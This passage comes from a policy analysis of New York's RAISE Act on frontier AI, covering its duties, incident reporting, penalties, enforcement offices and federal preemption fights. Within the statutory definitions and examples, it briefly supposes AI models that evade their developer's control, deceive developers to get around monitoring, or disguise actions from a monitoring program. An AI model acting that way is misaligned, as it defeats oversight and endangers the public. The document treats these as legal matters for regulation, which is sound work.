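Hochul presented the result as her own achievement and said on X that she cared about protecting people from AI's harms and the federal government did not. Bores called it a "major victory" over what he described as last-ditch attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill. Gounardes called it "an enormous win for the safety of our communities" on the New York State Senate website and told City & State that New York now had the strongest law in the country.

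OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the agreement, as did Tech:NYC, which had opposed the June 2025 bill. Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Its support suggests that the bill's sponsors gave up what it had disliked most.

Safety advocates had less to celebrate, because the parents who appealed to Hochul in December had wanted few changes and she had rewritten almost everything. Lapowsky's sources had feared that SB 53, which its supporters meant as a floor for AI regulation, would become the ceiling. Bores answered that the final law "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling". New York did go beyond California, but none of its additions limits what a company may release. Berman and Oberfield, business lawyers with no obvious stake in the safety debate, called the stakes for companies "modest" and wrote that the law did not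 go substantively further than California's.

Gounardes's claim is strongest when the law is compared with what he could have ended up with in the second week of December, either a copy of California's SB 53 or nothing. Compared with those outcomes, he won faster reports, higher fines for repeat violations and an office to administer the law. The claim is weak if the comparison is with the bill he had passed in June. His statement listed the law's advantages over California's but did not mention the ban he had lost. It also said the law "increases fines to $3 million", which is true only in comparison with California, since his own bill had set the figure at $30 million.

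The claim that it is "the strongest law in the country" is also debatable. California's SB 53, the only comparable state law at the time, protects employees who report dangers. The sponsors had cut a similar protection from their own bill in June, and Hochul's rewrite did not add it. In October 2026, before the law had taken effect, Gounardes introduced a stricter bill.

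## What does the final law require of AI developers?

The final law, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S8828, requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

### Which companies the law covers

The definitions narrow in four steps:

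- A foundation model is an AI model that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT qualify, while a program that only reads X-rays does not.
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.
- A frontier developer is a person or organization that has trained a frontier model or begun training one.
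- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The count of operations includes training after the first run. Developers usually follow that run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it toward the answers that score well. If the first run took 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the law covers the model.

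It is less clear whether a company that further trains someone else's open model is a frontier developer. A model's computing total includes the original training run, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount. A start-up that spends a few weeks fine-tuning a downloaded model is therefore probably not one. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies that modify models to check closely whether the law covers them.

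The revenue test counts all of the corporate group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, so Meta and Google would qualify on advertising alone. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 will have only the lighter duties until January 2028.

The law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only at its California headquarters, the law would not cover the model until someone deployed or operated it in New York. This limit could affect the duties on internal use, although a company with engineers in Manhattan would find it hard to withhold a useful model from them.

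| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | By the day of release |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | Large ones only | By the day of release |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Within 72 hours |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | All | At all times |
| Avoid false statements about following the safety framework | Large ones only | At all times |
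| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones only | From 1 January 2027, with a review every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones only | Every three months |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Large ones only | By 1 January 2027, with renewal every two years |

### What counts as catastrophic risk

Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's creation, storage, use or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

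- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Harm caused by a model that evades control can qualify under the law even if no crime is involved. If a model running part of a power grid ignored its operator's commands and caused a blackout that killed 60 people, the disaster could qualify even though it was neither theft nor murder.

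The definition excludes three sources of risk, including lawful activity by the federal government, such as a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model. It also excludes harm from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The remaining exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The last condition prevents a developer from excusing its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion clearly applies if a model repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook. It is less clear whether it applies if a model gathers facts from 40 published papers, puts the steps in order and explains why a user's last attempt failed, because every fact is public but the advice is not published in that form. Dangerous help from a model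 would probably look more like the second case, so the scope of the exclusion depends heavily on how courts interpret "substantially similar form."

The law also excludes losses in share value. If a model's cyberattack cost a bank $300 million and the bank's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count toward the threshold.

### The safety framework

The statute calls the safety framework a "frontier AI framework". A large frontier developer must describe in detail how it handles ten matters, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lists in full:

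- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the test results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
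- updating the framework, including deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering
- identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
- making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

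The law lists the topics a company must cover but leaves the content to the company. Each company decides how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and how it will respond if a model gives that much. The item on outside assessment is especially weak because a company must describe how it handles such assessment, but the text doesn't clearly require it to hire an assessor. A developer could try to comply by describing a very small program.

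The law requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model is safe enough for extensive internal use, as well as for customers. Developers often use a new model for their own research and programming before the public can buy it. At that stage, the model may have access to the company's code and computers, and the company may know less about its behavior than it will by the time of release.

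The developer must review its framework at least once a year but need not publish anything if the review changes nothing. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. A company could therefore raise one of its danger thresholds, release a model under the new threshold the next day, and explain the change four weeks later. It would still have to publish the model's test results on the day of release, and it could not mislead the public about which rules it was following.

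Companies may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must generally describe what type of information they removed and why.

### Reports on new models

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must list the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Most companies already publish this information, which doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

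A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can include them in a system card, the document on tests and known problems that many developers already publish with a new model. The law requires only summaries, so a company could reduce months of testing to a few pages, but it cannot leave out the results.

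Each large company describes in its own framework when a modified model is different enough to need a new report. Developers now update models often, and one that counts more of its updates as minor would publish fewer reports.

The law also defines deployment more narrowly than the June 2025 bill did. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to an outside party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a copy to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count, nor does using the model inside the company. The public may therefore learn nothing about a powerful model that its developer never releases.

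A large frontier developer must send the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. DIGIT is the new unit of the Department of Financial Services that administers the law. The summaries are due every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another reasonable schedule, and the National Law Review reports that current guidance gives developers 30 days after each quarter ends to submit them. The word "any" weakens the duty, because a company that carried out no new assessment in a quarter would seem to have nothing to summarize.

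### False statements

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

In the June 2025 bill, this rule covered only the documents that companies produced under the bill. The final law has no such limit, so it appears to cover interviews, advertisements and social media posts. For example, the attorney general could seek a fine from a large developer if its chief executive told reporters that a new model had shown no dangerous abilities after the company's own tests had found some. This is one of the few places where the final law is stricter than the June bill.

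### Critical safety incidents and the 72-hour clock

The law lists four types of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

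Theft or loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. Property damage alone can make an incident reportable only under the item on catastrophic risk. If a model acting without human direction did $2 billion of damage to computer systems, the incident would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The same attack with $400 million of damage and no injuries would not be reportable unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

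The wording is less clear about near-disasters. Suppose a model helps someone release enough nerve agent in a crowded station to kill hundreds, but only three people are injured. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk materialized, because fewer than 50 people were hurt. The state could answer that the risk did materialize and luck limited the harm. The statute doesn't define "loss of control" either.

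A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists both starting points, joined by "or", but does not specify which applies when they fall on different days.

For example, engineers might find records at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday showing that a model disguised its actions from a monitoring program, and a review committee might decide at 3 p.m. on Thursday that this was a critical safety incident. If the records alone justified a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the deadline is 9 a.m. on Friday. If the company could wait for the committee, it would have until 3 p.m. on Sunday. The first reading is more sensible, since otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying its decision. The National Law Review warns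 companies against assuming they can wait for final confirmation and recommends recording when staff learned the relevant facts.

The initial report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Sending a corrected report later is optional. When Hochul signed the original bill, she wrote that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unrelated party could describe the limits of what the developer knew, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text omits that allowance, which probably makes little difference because a short description can include what the developer doesn't know.

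If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that this notice does not replace the 72-hour report to DIGIT.

The 24-hour duty applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, which leaves a gap. If thieves stole a model's weights and threatened to use them in an attack the next day, the theft would not yet be an incident, since nobody had been injured. The law would not require the company to call the police, though a sensible company would do so anyway.

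Members of the public can report suspected incidents too. DIGIT has to review the developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

### Who sees the reports

Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which lets people request government records. DIGIT may share the reports with other government bodies, and the shared copies are also exempt. The law gives summaries of internal risks the same protection, but it mistakenly refers to summaries under section 1421, when the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption despite the mistake, and ordinary trade secret protections might cover the summaries anyway.

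Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a company may describe a weakness it hasn't yet repaired and will probably write more frankly if its competitors can't read the report. But it also means that people outside government may not hear of an incident for a long time, if at all.

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and leading legislators an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require DIGIT to publish the report. Because the law covers only a handful of companies, the office may struggle to include useful details without revealing which company was involved.

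The secrecy also affects enforcement. Under the June 2025 bill, developers would have sent incident reports straight to the attorney general. The final law sends them to DIGIT, which must consider forwarding them to the attorney general but does not have to.

DIGIT could eventually accept federal incident reporting rules in place of New York's if they were at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this route would send New York copies of its federal reports, and breaking the federal rules would also violate the state law. The substitution would cover only incident reporting, so the developer would still need its framework and transparency reports.

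### Penalties and exemptions

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The statute does not explain how to count violations. If a company went a year without publishing a framework, the attorney general might count each day as a new violation, while the company would argue that there was only one. The rules on disclosure statements avoid this problem by letting DIGIT, after a hearing, charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, plus whatever the company owed toward the office's expenses.

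As under the June 2025 bill, private citizens can't sue over violations of the act but can still bring claims under other laws.

The law has few exemptions. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, so a university that sold access to a frontier model might not be exempt. It fully exempts Empire AI, the universities' shared computing project, and its associated institute.

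Universities in other states get no exemption. MIT, for instance, has annual revenue well above $500 million, so it would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model that operated in New York. The definition of a developer covers only nongovernmental organizations, so it excludes federal laboratories.

### How the law compares with California's and Illinois's

New York took most of the text of its law from California's SB 53, and Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Polk (2026) notes that New York and California use the same revenue threshold and require the same type of framework. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, including those of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, match New York's almost word for word.

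| | New York (final law) | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| What the framework describes | In detail, how the company "handles" each matter | How it "approaches" each matter | How it "approaches" each matter |
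| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | None | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | Every two years | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | Yes | No | No |

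Illinois has since matched much of what New York added to California's text, including the shorter deadline, the disclosure statements and the fees. New York's law still goes further than Illinois's by requiring more detail, starting the framework duty a year earlier and letting DIGIT write rules. Those rules can cover what a company learns after an incident, so DIGIT could make the optional corrected report mandatory.

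The most important requirement missing from New York's law is an independent audit. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with the framework and transparency rules. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see passages the company has withheld from the public, and must report material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

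New York may benefit from these audits without requiring its own. A company is likely to use one framework in all three states. If its Illinois auditor finds that it broke that framework, anyone in New York can read the published finding, and New York's attorney general can investigate the same conduct as a violation of state law. But the auditor only checks whether a company followed its framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

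MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's law also has no whistleblower section. Illinois bars developers from punishing employees who report a violation of its act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers there must also let those employees report anonymously within the company and provide monthly updates on the investigation. These protections cover only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff rely on Illinois's general whistleblower law, as all staff in New York rely on section 740 of the Labor Law. New York's attorney general has encouraged people in the AI industry to come forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), but this gives them no additional legal rights.

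Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form one system. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasizes the laws' common template, and Crowell & Moring calls them a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

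For now, "common template" is the more accurate description. A company can use one set of definitions to decide whether an event is reportable in New York or Illinois, and can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The Illinois audit adds a real cost, but it doesn't conflict with New York's requirements.

### An example: a company with $2 billion in revenue

Suppose a privately owned AI company with an office in New York had revenue of $2 billion in 2026. It already sells one frontier model and plans to release another on 11 May 2027. On 1 September it will make a material change to its framework. Its calendar for 2027 would look like this:

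| Date | What the company must do | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | File a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts | The state, which publishes a list of companies that have filed |
| By 1 January | Publish its safety framework | Everyone |
| By 30 April | Send a summary of internal risk assessments for January to March | DIGIT, which may share it with other government bodies |
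| By 11 May | Publish a transparency report on the new model | Everyone |
| By 30 July | Send a summary for April to June | DIGIT, as above |
| By 1 October | Publish the changed framework and the reasons for the change | Everyone |
| By 30 October | Send a summary for July to September | DIGIT, as above |
| By the end of the year | Complete the yearly review of the framework | Nobody outside the company, unless the review leads to a material change |

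The summary for the last quarter would be due on 30 January 2028. The company would need a transparency report for the model it already sells only if it substantially modified that model, but its framework would have to cover the model from the first day.

A company that does business in California should already have done much of this work, because SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It will have a published framework and a process for assessing internal risks, but its lawyers would need to check that the framework is detailed enough for New York. One system card could serve for both states.

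If the company released the new model without a safeguard promised in its framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a second release without the safeguard if the state treated it as a later violation. Both sums are trivial for a company of this size, which would have more to fear from customers and investors learning that it had broken a public promise.

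If the company's revenue in 2026 had been $400 million, it would only have to provide the basic report on its new model and report any critical safety incidents, and the attorney general could not fine it under the act for failing to do either. If its revenue had been $2 billion but none of its models, finished or in training, exceeded 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have no obligations under the act.

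## How is New York preparing to enforce the law?

DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services, will collect registrations, reports and fees from the companies, and the attorney general will take violators to court. A research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks.

### Why a financial regulator runs it

Hochul proposed DIGIT in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, less than four weeks after she signed the original bill. She wanted a "central, authoritative body for digital safety" that would also coordinate the state's laws on social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing. Her announcement was vague about DIGIT's structure and authority, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). The RAISE Act requires only an office inside the department, reporting to its superintendent. In July,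 the governor's office said that DIGIT would focus first on large frontier developers, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

The department regulates banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. According to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent when Hochul signed the act, presented the new office as an extension of the department's existing work. She pointed to the department's rules on how financial companies adopt AI, but the RAISE Act governs the companies that build it.

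The department's cybersecurity rules are a closer match. Since 2017, financial companies have had to assess their own risks, write a security program that addresses them, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The RAISE Act requires much the same of AI developers. California sends its incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law firm Jones Walker contrasts this with the New York department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. In 2022, the department fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, ten times the highest fine in the RAISE Act, partly over weak cybersecurity.

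But banks fear the department partly because they need its permission to operate and its examiners can inspect their books. The act extends the department's authority to AI developers outside finance, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, but doesn't give it the same power over them. Developers register by giving notice, which DIGIT does not have to approve. This weakens the department, but it also gives companies less reason to leave. When the department began licensing cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, several stopped serving New Yorkers rather than apply.

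### Staff, money and rules

On 21 September 2026, about fourteen weeks before the law's start date, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that department employees with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff were due to join in the following weeks and months.

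The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports secondhand, in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, that the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act. The same article says the state had not settled how many people the office would employ. If each employee cost $200,000 a year with benefits, the whole sum would pay 52 people for a year and leave nothing for the computer systems. By comparison, a draft bill in Congress would authorize $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

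Large frontier developers must cover the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs, in "pro rata shares," but the New York State Senate's text does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If five companies split $10.4 million equally, each would owe about $2.1 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. If the department based the shares on total revenue, Google and Meta would pay almost all of the cost because of their advertising businesses.

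DIGIT can also write regulations. Alston & Bird says this power covers standards for model safety as well as reporting, a broad reading of a law mostly about disclosure. New York agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take comments for at least 60 days, so a rule proposed in early December could not become final before the law takes effect unless the department adopted it as an emergency rule.

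Until DIGIT adopts rules, companies will have to rely on the statute and the department's guidance, which sets the registration date and the quarterly deadlines for risk summaries. Legal advisers are already telling developers how to prepare. The National Law Review recommends simulating an incident to see whether staff recognize a reportable event and reach the right executive in time. It also recommends that companies make their public commitments match what they do, which a company could achieve either by testing more or by promising less.

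### Registration

The state opened its registration website, the RAISE Portal, on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to file a disclosure statement there. The statement must list every name the company does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three people who will answer official inquiries.

It must also identify the company's owners. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company names only owners of 50 percent or more. OpenAI's list would probably include Microsoft and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, each of which held about a quarter of the company after its 2025 reorganization. Meta might have nobody to name, because Mark Zuckerberg controls its votes with much less than 50 percent of its stock.

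Federal securities rules already require investors to disclose stakes above 5 percent in listed companies, so the difference matters less than it seems. Private developers have no such public record, and their investors may include competitors, suppliers or foreign governments.

A company must renew its filing every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the information changes materially. A private developer would therefore probably have to file again after raising money from a new investor who takes a 5 percent stake.

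The $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing or false statement also applies to a company that pays its share of the costs late. That amount is negligible for a large AI company, but the law also bars an unregistered large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to send the state a required document, so a missing disclosure statement could lead to that fine. The state has not explained how it would use these powers. A spokesperson declined to give details when the portal opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

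The state's list of registered companies will be useful because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that files acknowledges that it has trained such a model or started to. If a developer with very large models is missing from the list, the attorney general will have a reason to ask why.

### The attorney general's unit

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will lead enforcement of the act in court. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. It will also provide technical expertise to other investigators in the office and propose new policies.

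This partly answers the earlier worry that the attorney general would have no dedicated staff for the law. But the unit will have to divide its time between the RAISE Act, laws on chatbots that respond to suicidal users, children's use of chatbots and AI-generated intimate images, and work on scams and privacy. Unlike a frontier developer quietly skipping a promised test, problems in those other areas produce identifiable victims and frequent complaints.

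The unit also depends on DIGIT to pass on the companies' incident reports. James can get information from the companies' employees too. In September, her office publicized a website where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development, Spangler reports.

### The center at Binghamton

Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research in January 2026 and launched its testing program on the day the portal opened. The center's funding comes from a $30 million gift from donors and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg L.P. and a Binghamton graduate, led the donors. Binghamton's student newspaper, Pipe Dream, calls the state's share a capital investment. Capital money normally goes to buildings and equipment, so the gift may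 have to pay for much of the research.

The center's interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). More than 80 scientists from around the state will take part, using Empire AI's computers. Empire AI has about $340 million in public money and $160 million from private sources.

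The center will test advanced AI systems, advise officials, and work with DIGIT to review the companies' safety frameworks. It will also study uses of AI in medicine and science, and Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* describes it as a research hub for the whole state university system. Academic researchers get more credit for new discoveries than for reading compliance documents, so the reviews will need dedicated staff.

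Hochul calls the center independent, and it appears to be independent of the AI companies, none of which are among its reported donors. It is much less independent of Empire AI, the state's own AI project, because Secunda, the center's lead donor, also chairs Empire AI. Morrisett's university, Cornell, belongs to the AI Alliance, which ran ads against the RAISE Act in 2025, but that doesn't show that he agreed with them.

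### Can the state check what the companies tell it?

DIGIT can judge some violations with ordinary compliance staff, who can check whether a company has published a framework, whether the framework covers all ten required subjects, and whether a report arrived late. If a framework promises an outside test before every release and the report on a new model mentions none, a lawyer such as Gilman can also spot the problem without knowing any biology.

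Judging the quality of the tests is harder. Suppose a company reports that its model answered 30 percent of questions about troubleshooting virus experiments correctly, while human experts managed 40 percent, and concludes that the model is below its danger threshold. A reviewer would need to know whether the testers had turned off the model's refusals, how many attempts it got at each question, whether it could search the internet, and how the company chose its experts. Any of these could change the conclusion, and the company could leave all of them out of its published summary. The sections on reporting entitle DIGIT to summaries and incident reports, but do not mention test data or access to models.

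The center could run its own tests, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies make public. Researchers can pay to use a model once it is on sale, but they would be testing it with its safeguards in place, and a refusal to discuss viruses reveals little about how much the model knows. They can test open models more thoroughly by running them on Empire AI's computers and removing the safeguards. For unreleased models, they would need the companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access to some models through voluntary agreements, and New York could ask for the same.

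DIGIT may not be able to show the center its most useful documents either. The law lets it share reports with other government bodies, which could include a state university, but Cornell and Columbia are private. DIGIT must also restrict summaries of internal risks to authorized people. It could perhaps authorize individual scientists, but it would have to settle the question of access before they could compare the companies' private accounts with their public ones.

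The state therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Supporters of the law can reply that lying is risky, because the attorney general can seek fines for false statements and subpoena records when investigating a business for repeated illegality. The final law dropped the duty to keep detailed test results, but those records may well exist anyway, because the National Law Review advises developers to preserve their evaluations and the evidence behind their public statements. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which will provide another check, and in September Newsom ordered California officials to speed up their own system of independent audits, StateScoop reports. In 2027, though, New York will mostly find out about a misleading report if an employee speaks up or something goes wrong.

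Incident reports are kept secret, much as bank regulators keep their examination findings confidential so that banks will be frank with them. But bank examiners can look at the records themselves, which makes it easier for the public to trust findings it can't see. DIGIT has no similar inspections. Its yearly report could make up for some of this if DIGIT published it, which would cost almost nothing. WRFA described the report as public in its account of the governor's plans.

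Critics' complaint about Empire AI's exemption has become more awkward for the state, which now uses the consortium's computers to judge companies that are not exempt. The practical danger is small, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million at the rental price used earlier, more than a quarter of Empire AI's total funding, and many universities share its machines. If chips become much cheaper, the consortium could eventually train a frontier model, and the law would not require it to publish anything or report an incident. Without the exemption, a consortium with less than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, would have had only the lighter duties of a small developer, so the legislature could have removed the objection without adding much burden.

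## Can Washington override the law?

Congress can override the RAISE Act by passing a law that displaces it. The president can't do so by executive order, although he can have federal lawyers challenge it in court and try to withhold money from New York. Between May 2025 and early December 2026, members of Congress proposed several measures to displace state AI laws, and none passed.

### What Congress can do and a president can't

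The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. When Congress preempts a subject, states can't enforce their own laws on it, even if those laws haven't been repealed. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples. The Airline Deregulation Act stopped states from regulating air fares and routes, and the Clean Air Act leaves them little power over emissions from new cars unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces a state law even though the federal law doesn't expressly say so, for example because a company couldn't obey both. But Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models that the RAISE Act could conflict with.

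An executive order instructs federal agencies, which can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within powers Congress has given them. A president who dislikes a state law can therefore ask Congress to act, or ask a court to find that the law violates the Constitution or a federal statute.

### The ten-year ban

In May 2025, House Republicans put a clause in their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Gounardes and Bores warned of "a 10-year regulatory vacuum," called the proposal "abdication," and argued that no industry should go ten years without oversight.

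The House passed the budget bill on 22 May, three weeks before New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. If the House's version of the clause had become law, Hochul could still have signed the RAISE Act, but the attorney general could not have enforced it until 2035. The Senate's version made the ban a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money, so New York could have kept its law by giving up the funds.

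In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill.

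### The December 2025 order

Trump said on 8 December 2025 that he would act on his own, and signed an executive order three days later. It directed the attorney general, then Pam Bondi, to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state rules.

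Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memo gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that she expected to argue that the laws were unlawful, unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules.

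None of this changed what AI companies had to do in New York, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The threat to funding was more immediate. Trump had directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with AI laws it judged onerous. New York's allocation was about $665 million, but the order applied only to money left over after a state paid to build its networks. A state could also argue that Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and that a president can't add an AI condition to a rural internet program.

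Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected. By June 2026 the administration's campaign had "stalled in the courts", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Gounardes attacked the plan twice. On 8 December he and Bores said that Trump was giving technology billionaires a chance to make "massive profits" without regard to the risks. Their statement, *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* (New York State Senate, 2025), also called the RAISE Act "first-in-the-nation". New York's legislature had acted first, but California, unlike New York, already had a signed law.

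On the day of the order, Gounardes called it "autocratic" and said that "Republicans have no plan to create a national AI safety standard" (the New York State Senate's *Trump's Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk* (2025)). The title exaggerates, since the order didn't ban anything. The exaggeration may have been deliberate, because he was still waiting for Hochul's signature and a hostile president gave her a reason to act.

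### The case for one national rule

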